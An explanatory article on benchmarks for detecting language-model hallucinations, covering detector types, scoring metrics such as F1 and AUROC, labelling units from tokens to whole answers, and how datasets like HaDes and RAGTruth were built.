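# Benchmarks for hallucination detection in language models: token-level labels and question-answering tests

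## What does a hallucination detector do, and how is it tested?

A hallucination is text generated by a language model that is false or that has no support in the source material supplied with the request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write fluently whether or not the content is right, so readers often cannot spot the error from the wording. A hallucination detector is any procedure that scores generated text, or parts of it, for hallucination. Developers use the scores to withhold doubtful answers, send them for further checking, or highlight the doubtful words for an editor.

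Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of texts with the errors already marked. Some mark individual words as false or unsupported, while others mark a whole answer as right or wrong.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens:

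$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the logarithm of this product. In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call this log-probability a natural measure of confidence in an answer.

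The product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, about the same as the three-token answer above, even though that answer included a token with a probability of about 0.5. Many researchers therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they concede that the practice has some empirical success but "little theoretical justification". A deeper problem is that the probability belongs to a string of words, not to its meaning. A model can assign nearly all its probability to answers that mean Paris, but split it among many phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

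### False, or unsupported

Kang and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucinations, which are false about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which lack support in a source that the model was supposed to follow. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a passage that dates the founding of Google to 2001. The answer "1998" is correct but is a faithfulness hallucination because it departs from the passage, while "2001" follows the passage but is a factuality hallucination. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose which kind to count.

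The choice also matters for real text. One BBC article mentions a "Mr Juncker", which a summarization model expanded to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by that model. Of the items that were absent from the article, 441 were true and 421 were either false or impossible to confirm. If someone used a perfect detector of unsupported items to catch only falsehoods, about half of the items it flagged would be false alarms.

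That proportion varies between studies. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark unsupported text in summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the added material was wrong. Only one of their four summarization models had general pretraining, and it added the highest share of true material. They also marked phrases of any kind, whereas Cao and colleagues looked only at entities. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

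*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By 2025 the answer is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition, because it matches the training data. If a supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but is a hallucination, because it contradicts the input. The distinction is useful in practice because a model that declines to answer when unsure will invent less, but this does not add to its knowledge. Consistency with the training data is hard to test, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on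 it.

Researchers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently, so "false" and "unsupported" are safer terms. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination distorts something in the document and an extrinsic one adds something that is not there. For Bang and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input or goes beyond it, while an extrinsic one conflicts with the training data. Mr Juncker's first name is therefore extrinsic under the first definition and intrinsic under the second.

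### Errors that change on a second try

Sampling is partly random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation when it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their medical example, a model asked about the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical each time.

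Confabulations are only a subset of errors. Farquhar and colleagues exclude mistakes that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception, falsehoods that it produces because training rewarded them, and systematic failures of reasoning. A detector that compares several sampled answers may catch a confabulation, but it is unlikely to catch a misconception that appears in every sample, because the answers don't disagree.

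Tests seldom distinguish arbitrary wrong answers from consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues used question-answering datasets with reference answers, where both kinds count as wrong. They conclude that their results are a lower bound on how well their method detects confabulations, the arbitrary kind. That is plausible, but the datasets can't confirm it because they don't label which wrong answers are arbitrary.

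### Kinds of detector

Most detectors belong to one of five families, though some combine two.

- Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to separate supported text from unsupported text. LettuceDetect, for instance, learned from human annotations and labels every token.
- Prompted models are general-purpose language models with instructions to find the errors in a text, as when Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, had GPT-5-mini pick out the unsupported spans.
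- Token-probability scores turn the probabilities described above into a single number for the answer, or for a part of it.
- Sampling-based scores measure how far several answers to the same question disagree; semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before it measures their spread, is one of these.
- Probes of internal states are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and related methods use its attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

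Which of these detectors a developer can use often depends on their access to the model. Probes need access to the model's internals, and token-probability scores need the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Prompted models and many sampling-based scores need only text.

An uncertainty method is a detector that scores how unsure the model was, using its probabilities or how much its sampled answers vary. It needs no outside evidence, so it is easy to apply to a new question, but its score is only indirect evidence of whether an answer is true. Hajji and colleagues tested several uncertainty methods on six open models. They found that sampling-based scores such as semantic entropy worked for gaps in knowledge but generally failed when an answer departed from a supplied passage. A model can ignore the passage consistently, so its answers may vary little even when they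 are unfaithful to it. Which detector scores best can therefore depend on how a benchmark defines "hallucination".

### Texts, labels and a score

Every test of a detector needs texts for it to examine, labels marking where the errors are, and a score for how well its output matches the labels. The two main approaches to testing differ in all three.

In the token and span tradition the text may run to a paragraph, and the labels pick out particular words. Here is an invented example, with the false words in italics:

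> The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened in *1925* for a World's Fair, and it was the tallest structure in the world until the *Empire State* Building overtook it in 1930.

(The tower opened in 1889, and the Chrysler Building overtook it.) Three of the 32 words get the label 1 and the other 29 get 0. The detector also labels each word 1 or 0, and the test compares the two sets of labels. Huang and Lane converted six human-annotated datasets to this form, covering summaries, translations, biographies and several other kinds of text.

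In sequence-level tests, the text is usually a short answer to a factual question, and the whole answer gets one label. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" It answered that the protein inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR. The reference answer describes a lipid transfer protein, so the whole answer is labelled wrong, and nobody marks which words are wrong. The detector, typically an uncertainty method, also gives the answer a single score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes the current standard for comparing uncertainty methods. Researchers compute a score for every answer, use a correctness function (a rule or a model) to mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the high scores fall on the wrong answers.

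### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

The arithmetic is the same whether the items are words or answers. Take six invented answers, with a detector's uncertainty score for each:

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.7 | wrong |
| D | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.4 | wrong |
| F | 0.2 | right |

The detector needs a threshold to turn these scores into yes-or-no verdicts. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags answers A, B, C and D. A and C are true positives (flagged and wrong), while B and D are false positives (flagged but right). E is a false negative, a wrong answer that the detector did not flag.

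Precision is the share of flagged items that really are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flagged:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.50 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

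AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one wrong and one right answer}}$$

Three wrong answers and three right ones make nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A scores higher than all three right answers, C scores higher than D and F, and E scores higher than only F, so the wrong answer has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, or 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

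If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, the detector also flags E, which raises precision to 0.60, recall to 1, and F1 to 0.75. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because the order of the answers has not changed.

Each tradition has a reason for its usual choice of score. About 11% of the words in an average SHAM-Bench response are hallucinated, so a detector that never flagged anything would label about 89% of words correctly. Its F1 would be zero, which better reflects its usefulness. Huang and Lane chose F1 because the large majority of sound words does not dominate it. Some uncertainty methods give scores between 0 and 1 and others give negative numbers with no lower limit, so no single threshold suits them all. Kang and colleagues report that the field generally prefers measures that don't require a threshold, such as AUROC. However, a developer who wants to deploy a detector with a good AUROC still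 has to choose a threshold.

A score can also reach an AUROC above 0.5 by tracking something other than hallucination, such as the length of the response. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty methods on four datasets and found that their link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The paper used three fairly small models from 2023, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones. One of the datasets, RAGTruth, contains responses written from supplied documents, and the paper counted a response as hallucinated if human annotators had marked any part of it. For the larger of the two Llama 2 models, the best of the 46 methods reached an AUROC of 0.69, while counting the tokens in the response reached 0.75. The share of responses containing errors rose from 27% in the shortest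 fifth to 85% in the longest.

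## What gets labelled: a token, a span, a claim or a whole answer?

Agnimo and colleagues gave each RAGTruth response a single label, hallucinated or not, although the annotators had marked particular words. Conversions like this are common because benchmarks attach labels to units of different sizes. The choice of unit affects how large an error appears to be and what score a detector gets for finding it. The following sentence, which contains one mistake, shows the differences:

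> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes in physics.

Curie won two Nobel Prizes, but only the 1903 prize was in physics. The 1911 prize was in chemistry. The rest of the sentence is true.

### Units from the token to the answer

Tokens are the smallest units that detectors commonly label. The Curie sentence has 15 words and at least 16 tokens, since the full stop usually counts as one and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may split a name or a year. Models write token by token, so a detector that judges each token could stop a false statement before it is complete. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, argue for token labels partly because judging a whole sentence or document may be too coarse to prevent false content in real time. The drawback is that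 few tokens can be checked alone. The token "in", for example, is neither true nor false by itself. Words have the same drawback, but they don't change with the tokenizer.

A span is a run of consecutive characters or tokens that an annotator marks as one piece. It can record that "two Nobel Prizes in physics" is one mistake rather than five. Because a span can't have gaps, an annotator who blames the combination of "two" and "physics" has to mark either two separate spans or everything between them as well. Papers use these terms loosely. *RAGTruth* (2024) describes its annotations as word-level, *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes the same annotations as span-level, and *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports that the official scores count characters.

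An entity is usually a name, a place, a date or something similar, but *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any group of words that forms a unit of meaning, such as "strategic thinking". Its entities average 1.63 words. A date such as "March 9, 1941" gets one label instead of one for each part, and neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as not hallucinated.

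A claim is a single statement that someone can check by itself. The best-known version is the atomic fact, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They wanted to measure how accurate language models were when writing biographies, and found sentences too coarse for the purpose. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Earlier researchers had either failed such a sentence outright or added a label for partial support, which is subjective and can lead to low agreement. With atomic facts, the score of a response $y$ is a simple proportion:

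$$f(y) = \frac{\text{atomic facts in } y \text{ that the knowledge source supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in } y}$$

The score for a model is the average over its responses, leaving out any in which it declined to answer. The Curie sentence might break down into these four claims:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie was born in 1867.
- Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
- Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics.

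Only the last claim is false, so the sentence scores 0.75. But if someone else wrote that claim as "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics", all four claims would be true, and the sentence would score 1 despite being false. Dividing a sentence into claims therefore takes some judgement. Min, Krishna and colleagues had a language model draft a list of facts, and their human experts then split 18% of these and merged 34%.

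A claim label also depends on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The first sometimes fails, even for biographies. For example, one response called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer, which is debatable because he had produced a music video but was not known as a producer.

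Sentences are easier to separate than claims, and every word of a text belongs to a sentence. But when whole sentences are labelled, the sentence about Curie gets the same label as one in which her birthplace, birth year and prizes are all wrong.

A label on the whole answer is the simplest to store and compare, but its meaning depends on the question and on how the benchmark judges the answer. Suppose the question was where Marie Curie was born, and the reference answer was "Warsaw". A correctness function that checks only for agreement with the reference would mark the Curie sentence right, but a benchmark that fails any response containing a false statement would mark it wrong.

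The hallucination rate is the share of units that carry a hallucination label. For this one mistake, it ranges from 6% to 100%:

| Unit | Number in the Curie sentence | Hallucinated | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 16, if no word is split | 1 ("physics") | 6% |
| Word, narrow label | 15 | 1 ("physics") | 7% |
| Word, broad label | 15 | 5 ("two Nobel Prizes in physics") | 33% |
| Span | no fixed number | 1 | undefined |
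| Entity | 12, on one way of grouping the words | 1 ("physics") | 8% |
| Claim | 4, as listed above | 1 | 25% |
| Sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Researchers can't calculate what share of spans are hallucinated, because unmarked text isn't divided into spans. They therefore usually convert spans to tokens, words or characters before counting.

### The overlap rule

The usual conversion is that a token is positive if it overlaps a marked span. If $S$ is the set of marked spans and $t_i$ is the $i$-th token, Huang and Lane write the token's label as:

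$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_i \text{ overlaps some span } s \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They apply the same rule to the spans that a detector predicts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, specify that "overlap" means any non-empty intersection, so one shared character is enough. A whole token therefore becomes positive even if only part of it was marked. If the sentence had said 1868 and an annotator had marked only the final digit, the whole year would be positive under a tokenizer that keeps years whole, but only the "8" would be positive under one that splits the year into "186" and "8".

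Tokenizers affect the scores too. Suppose the label is on "physics" and a detector flags "two Nobel Prizes in physics". With one token per word, one of the five flagged tokens is correct, so precision is 0.20. If the tokenizer split "physics" into "phys" and "ics", two of six would be correct. Precision would rise to 0.33 and F1 from 0.33 to 0.50, with no change in the text, the label or the prediction. In real text, the words that tokenizers split are often rare names, so a wrong rare name can affect the score more than a wrong common word.

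The tokens may come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) treats the writing model as closed and uses a second, open model to analyse its answers. The token labels follow the open model's tokenizer, so replacing that model can change the number of positives. Character-level scores such as RAGTruth's avoid this problem, although they give long words more weight. The phrase has 27 characters and "physics" has 7, so the character-level F1 for the same prediction is 0.41.

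### Boundary ambiguity

Annotators can mark the error in "two Nobel Prizes in physics" in several places. Changing "two Nobel Prizes" to "a Nobel Prize" makes the sentence about Curie true, which suggests that the error is in "two". Changing "physics" to "physics and chemistry" also makes it true, but puts the error at the end. Another annotator may feel that no single word is wrong and mark the whole phrase. The annotators agree about the facts, so more research on Curie would not settle where the label belongs. This is boundary ambiguity, in which annotators agree that a text contains an error but there is no single correct answer about where the error begins and ends.

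*LettuceDetect* reproduces a RAGTruth example in which the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%" and the response has "highest 75%". The annotator marked both "highest" and "75%", although replacing either one would have fixed the error.

Scores treat these choices very differently. For the Curie sentence, counted in words:

| Label | Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "physics" | the five-word phrase | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
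| "physics" | "two" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the five-word phrase | "physics" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| the five-word phrase | "two" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If the label is on "physics", a detector that flags "two" gets the same zero as one that flags "Warsaw", even though it has arguably found the mistake. Huang and Lane note that some datasets in their benchmark tend to use minimal spans and others use broader ones, so a detector that marks spans consistently can gain points on one dataset and lose them on another. They expect these differences to leave the overall ranking of detectors unchanged, but they don't test this.

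Changing the measure only partly helps. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of units shared by the label and the prediction by the number that appear in either. For the phrase against "physics", IoU is 1/5, or 0.20. Because $\text{IoU} = F_1 / (2 - F_1)$ increases with F1, both measures rank the predictions for a given text in the same order. Exact matching requires the same first and last character, so it would give the phrase zero.

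*Mycelium* (2026) reports a more lenient measure, Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to a prediction lying inside a marked span. A detector that flagged only "physics" would get full credit when the label covers the whole phrase. But the score is easy to game. On Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual collection of answers with marked spans, predicting one character inside each marked span covered only 3.1% of the marked characters, for an IoU of 0.031, yet achieved a perfect score of 1. A benchmark that ignores boundaries altogether can therefore give a precise detector and a nearly useless one the same score.

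### Carrying labels up, but not down

Word labels can be converted into sentence labels by counting a sentence as positive if it contains or touches a marked span. The same rule works for a whole response, and *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to the question-answering part of RAGTruth. RAGTruth's annotators had also recorded whether each span contradicted the source or merely lacked support, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. The conversion discards these details and the number of errors, so a long response with one subtly unsupported word gets the same label as one that is mostly invented.

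The conversion does not work in reverse. If we know only that the Curie sentence is false, the error could be in any non-empty selection of its 15 words, and there are 32,767 of those. Only a "no error" label can be safely applied to each word, since a sentence with no errors has no wrong words. Even that is unsafe for a whole answer marked right only because it matched a reference, since the rest of the answer may contain errors.

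Researchers sometimes apply a positive label to every part of the labelled text anyway, because they have no finer labels. Furumai and colleagues tested a token-level detector on HalluRAG, a dataset that labels only sentences, by marking every token in each hallucinated sentence as positive. They call the results pseudo-labels and acknowledge that these are coarser and noisier than human span labels. This method would mark all 15 words of the Curie sentence as positive. A detector that correctly flagged only "physics" would then have a recall of 1/15 and an F1 of 0.125, while one that flagged every word would get a perfect score. A good result on pseudo-labels is therefore weak evidence that a detector can locate errors inside a sentence.

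Claims are harder to convert into token labels because they are rewritten statements and may not appear word for word in the text. Yeh and colleagues built their entity labels by using GPT-4o to map FActScore's claims back to the original biographies, then checking and correcting the results. One sentence gave a man's birth date as March 9, 1941, and his birthplace as Ramos Mejia. The claim about the date was true but the claim about the place was false, so the error had to be in "Ramos Mejia".

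This works well when each claim has its own piece of text. The Curie claims overlap, so the boundaries of the error still depend on which claims are listed and how they are worded. If "won two Nobel Prizes" is true and "won two Nobel Prizes in physics" is false, the error is marked at "in physics". If the list has "won a Nobel Prize in physics" as the true claim instead, the error is marked at "two".

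A detector's token scores also have to be combined into a score for a longer unit. Furumai and colleagues use the highest token score as the score for the whole answer, which matches the rule for labels. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores within each entity. If a detector gave "physics" 0.9 and the other 14 words 0.1 each, the highest score would be 0.9 and the average about 0.15. An average over a long text can hide a single error almost completely. Using the highest score can flag a correct answer by mistake, especially a long one, because more tokens give the detector more chances to produce one high score by accident.

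### Errors with no obvious place

An omission leaves no text to label, so token and span labels could not record it unless the benchmark added a special mark for missing text. Min, Krishna and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. Its factual precision is high, although a reader would find it incomplete. FActScore does not measure recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. A label on the whole answer could record the omission if the correctness function requires completeness.

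A sentence can contain true facts but relate them wrongly. Take the invented sentence "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 and then moved to Paris." She did both, but she moved to Paris in 1891. The obvious word to mark is "then", which an entity-based scheme could treat as neutral. Checking a list of claims catches the mistake only if the list includes a claim about the order of events. A list with just "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911" and "Curie moved to Paris" would score 1. The Curie sentence about physics is a milder case of the same problem, because the number of prizes and the field each match something true about her.

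When a model reasons in steps, one error can lead to others. Suppose a model writes that the prizes came in 1903 and 1911, that the gap was therefore 9 years, and that half the gap was 4.5 years. The gap was actually 8 years, so the 4.5 is also wrong, even though the model divided correctly. An annotator could reasonably mark only the 9, where the reasoning first failed, or the 4.5 as well, so a benchmark needs a rule for which to mark.

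Many systems for checking mathematics label each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Min, Pang and colleagues object that free-form solutions often lack clear boundaries between steps, and that a step label can't show which part of the step is wrong, so they train a detector on token labels instead. But token labels can miss errors too. When preparing its training data, the team discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the labelling models had found no bad token. All the token labels in such a solution are 0, so under the rule for carrying labels up from tokens to the whole solution, it would be wrongly labelled correct.

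The last difficulty is how to label words that don't belong only because an earlier word is wrong. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris, the capital of France", the last four words describe Paris correctly, but they don't belong in the sentence because she was born in Warsaw. Marking only "Paris" as hallucinated gives one positive word, while marking the description too gives five.

FActScore has a separate label, "irrelevant", for many of these cases. One biography said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a television programme, which Wikipedia did not support. Annotators marked her appearance as not supported and the fact that the programme was a TV show as irrelevant. Irrelevant facts still count in the denominator of the score, so they lower it. ChatGPT scored 58%, and leaving out the irrelevant facts would raise that to about 65%, based on the paper's overall label shares.

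### Binary and graded labels

A binary label forces every unit to be either hallucinated or not. A graded label records the share of annotators who marked it, and so keeps some of their disagreement. Suppose five people annotate the Curie sentence. Three mark "physics", one marks "two", and one marks the whole phrase. The shares are:

| Words | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| "two" | 0.4 |
| "Nobel", "Prizes", "in" | 0.2 each |
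| "physics" | 0.8 |
| the other ten words | 0 |

Turning these shares back into binary labels requires a cut-off. Only "physics" is positive if more than half of the five annotators must agree, but the entire phrase is positive if one annotator is enough. A detector that flagged the entire phrase would get an F1 of 0.33 with the first cut-off and 1 with the second.

Competitions have used different cut-offs for how many annotators must mark text as hallucinated. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), Mu-SHROOM gives text a hard label if more than half of the annotators marked it and a soft label if at least one did. It scores hard labels with IoU and soft labels with Spearman correlation. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a later competition in the same series, which also gives every character a graded value but counts any character with a value above zero when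 calculating IoU.

Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is high when the characters that more annotators marked also get higher scores from the detector. A detector that gave "physics" 0.3, "two" 0.2, the rest of the phrase 0.1 and everything else 0 would correlate perfectly with the shares above, even though its scores are much lower. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error.

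Whole outputs can also have graded labels. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) describes the first SHROOM competition, in which five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each output, and the majority decided the binary label. The share of annotators who marked an output as a hallucination was often not close to 0 or 1, which suggests that hallucinations are not always clear-cut, although the organizers caution that a group larger than five might have produced a clearer split. Models can also provide the labels. Min, Pang and colleagues average several models' labels for each token and, for evaluation, treat a token as hallucinated if the average exceeds 0.5.

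If a word has a share of 0.4, some annotators may have doubted that there was an error at all, or they may all have seen one and disagreed about its location. We can't tell which from the share alone. A majority rule can also discard an error that every annotator found. If four people annotate the Curie sentence and two mark "two" while the other two mark "physics", each word has a share of 0.5. Neither passes a threshold of more than half, so no word in the sentence is labelled as hallucinated.

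## How are token-level and span-level benchmarks built?

Annotators who agree that a sentence is wrong may still mark different words. A benchmark can avoid this problem by choosing the words for them. For the HaDes dataset (2022), Liu and colleagues used a program to replace some of the words in Wikipedia passages. Annotators then looked at one replacement at a time and decided whether it was a hallucination.

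HaDes appeared a few months before ChatGPT. Since then, most builders of token-level and span-level benchmarks have collected answers from language models and had people or other models mark the errors.

### Altered Wikipedia text

The program left the first two sentences of each passage unchanged so that a detector would always have some context. From the third sentence on, it masked random words and whole names. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, then generated replacements other than the original word. The program made 20 versions of each passage and kept the most fluent one, as measured by GPT-2, an early text generator.

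One passage describes Operation Valkyrie, a German emergency plan that army officers modified to seize power. In the original, the officers intended to "disarm" the SS. The altered version changed this to "to directly attack", which the annotators called a hallucination. It also changed labourers "working in" German factories to labourers "employed by" them, which was not a hallucination because the meaning stayed the same.

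The program produced about a million altered passages, too many to annotate. In the first rounds, about 90% of the replacements were hallucinations, and Liu and colleagues wanted a more even split. After each of the 14 rounds, they trained a detector on the labels collected so far and used it to choose the next batch. They skipped items that were easy for the detector, along with many in which one name or date had replaced another. At least four annotators judged each item, and only items on which the annotators reached a consensus were kept. The final dataset has 10,954 items, of which 54.5% are hallucinations.

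Annotators saw the original passage next to the altered one. Liu and colleagues included the original because people had struggled to agree in an earlier attempt to label GPT-3 text, when they had nothing to compare it to. Detectors receive only the altered passage, with the words in question highlighted. In the "online" version of the test, they receive only the text up to that point, as they would when checking a model's output while it is being generated.

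### Translations and summaries

Translations and summaries can be compared with their source text. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) proposed labelling every token of such outputs as supported by the source or not. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as supported. Missing content gets no label, with a partial exception for errors that reverse the meaning. For example, if the source means "this is not a book" and the translation is "this is a book", the hallucinated span is "this is".

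For the translation data, two systems translated 250 Chinese sentences (150 from patents and 100 about COVID-19) into English. Three bilingual annotators saw the source, a reference translation and the system's output. They first classified each output as incomprehensible, faithful or hallucinated, then tagged the unsupported tokens in the hallucinated ones. Each label was decided by majority vote. For summaries, Zhou and colleagues reused the spans that Maynez and colleagues had collected for 500 BBC articles and converted them to token labels, again by majority vote.

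Hallucination rates were much higher for summarization than for translation. Annotators marked 18% and 11% of the tokens from the two translation systems as hallucinated, compared with between 38% and 53% of the tokens from the four summarization systems. The summaries were single sentences, so one unsupported phrase could make up much of the text.

All of this test text is real system output. Zhou and colleagues used inserted errors only to train their detector. They took correct sentences, masked some of the words, and had the BART model fill the gaps without access to the source. An algorithm then compared the two versions and labelled the changed words as hallucinated.

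### Inserted errors and real ones

Inserting errors takes little work, and the builder knows exactly where they are, but they may not resemble the errors that models make on their own. *UHGEval* (2023), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of freely generated text, makes this criticism of HaDes and of HaluEval, a dataset whose builders instructed a model to write wrong answers, for example by pretending to misunderstand the question. *RAGTruth* gives a similar reason for collecting natural responses.

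The errors in HaDes seem to differ from those that real systems make. One item says that a Colombian cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 "was born in April, 1992", where the original said that he died then. A model writing from left to right would probably be less likely to make this mistake because it would already have the racing dates in its context. The screening also removed many swaps of one name or date for another, which real systems do make. Zhou and colleagues found that nouns were the most common hallucinated words in both translation and summarization.

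Their experiment also offers a partial test of the objection, since the detector learned from inserted errors and then faced real ones. On translations it worked fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.42, against 0.29 and 0.10 for the best simple rule. On summaries it scored between 0.55 and 0.66, which sounds similar but means much less. If a share $p$ of all tokens is hallucinated, a detector that flags every token has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so:

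$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Assuming that the scores pool all tokens, a detector that flagged every token would, at the rates above, score between 0.55 and 0.69 on the summaries but only 0.31 and 0.20 on the translations. The summaries therefore provide almost no evidence that training on inserted errors helps to find real ones, while the translations provide some. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their detector did poorly on summaries partly because it could process only the first part of each article.

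Benchmark builders still insert errors where natural ones would be expensive to label. *Beyond Document Grounding* introduces a benchmark for answers about source code, developer tool output and structured documents, as well as ordinary text. Its builders insert small errors into correct answers, which gives them exact character-level labels. A detector that does well on such a benchmark can find inserted errors, but it could score quite differently on natural ones.

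### People marking the output of chatbots

*RAGTruth* is the largest of the human-labelled datasets here, with 17,790 responses. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant documents and the model writes its response from them. Six models each responded to the same 2,965 prompts: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The prompts covered three tasks:

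- In question answering, the model had a question about daily life and three retrieved passages to answer it from.
- In data-to-text writing, it had a record of a restaurant or bar from Yelp, with up to three customer reviews, and wrote an overview of the business.
- In summarization, it had a news article.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the model's input, with all six responses on the same page. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. In one example, the source says that 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The response recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotator marked that whole phrase as an evident conflict, although only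 the numbers would need to change.

A statement is labeled a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, even if it is true. For example, a model's claim that a restaurant takes credit cards gets a label if the restaurant's record doesn't mention them. The builders justify this strict rule by saying that models often get such details wrong and that RAG systems usually instruct them not to add facts of their own. They also put an extra tag on statements that may be true, so other researchers can leave them out. Another tag covers blank fields. If the record has no value for outdoor seating and the model writes that there is none, this is also a hallucination, because a blank field doesn't show that the restaurant lacks outdoor seating.

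In RAGTruth, 43.1% of responses contain at least one hallucination. The rate is 68.6% for restaurant overviews and 29.4% for the other responses. These overviews contain 65% of the 14,289 marked spans, so a detector's overall score depends heavily on how well it checks the overviews against Yelp records. The four open models produced 93% of the hallucinated spans. GPT-4 hallucinated in about 14% of its responses and Mistral 7B in about 66%. All six models date from 2023, and the dataset has few hallucinations from even the best of them.

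FAVABench accompanies FAVA, a detector described in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024). FAVA retrieves documents related to a text, marks the errors in the text, and corrects them where it can. It sorts errors into six types, but other researchers often drop these distinctions. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), for instance, reduced the six types to one when adapting FAVA's training data for its own detector.

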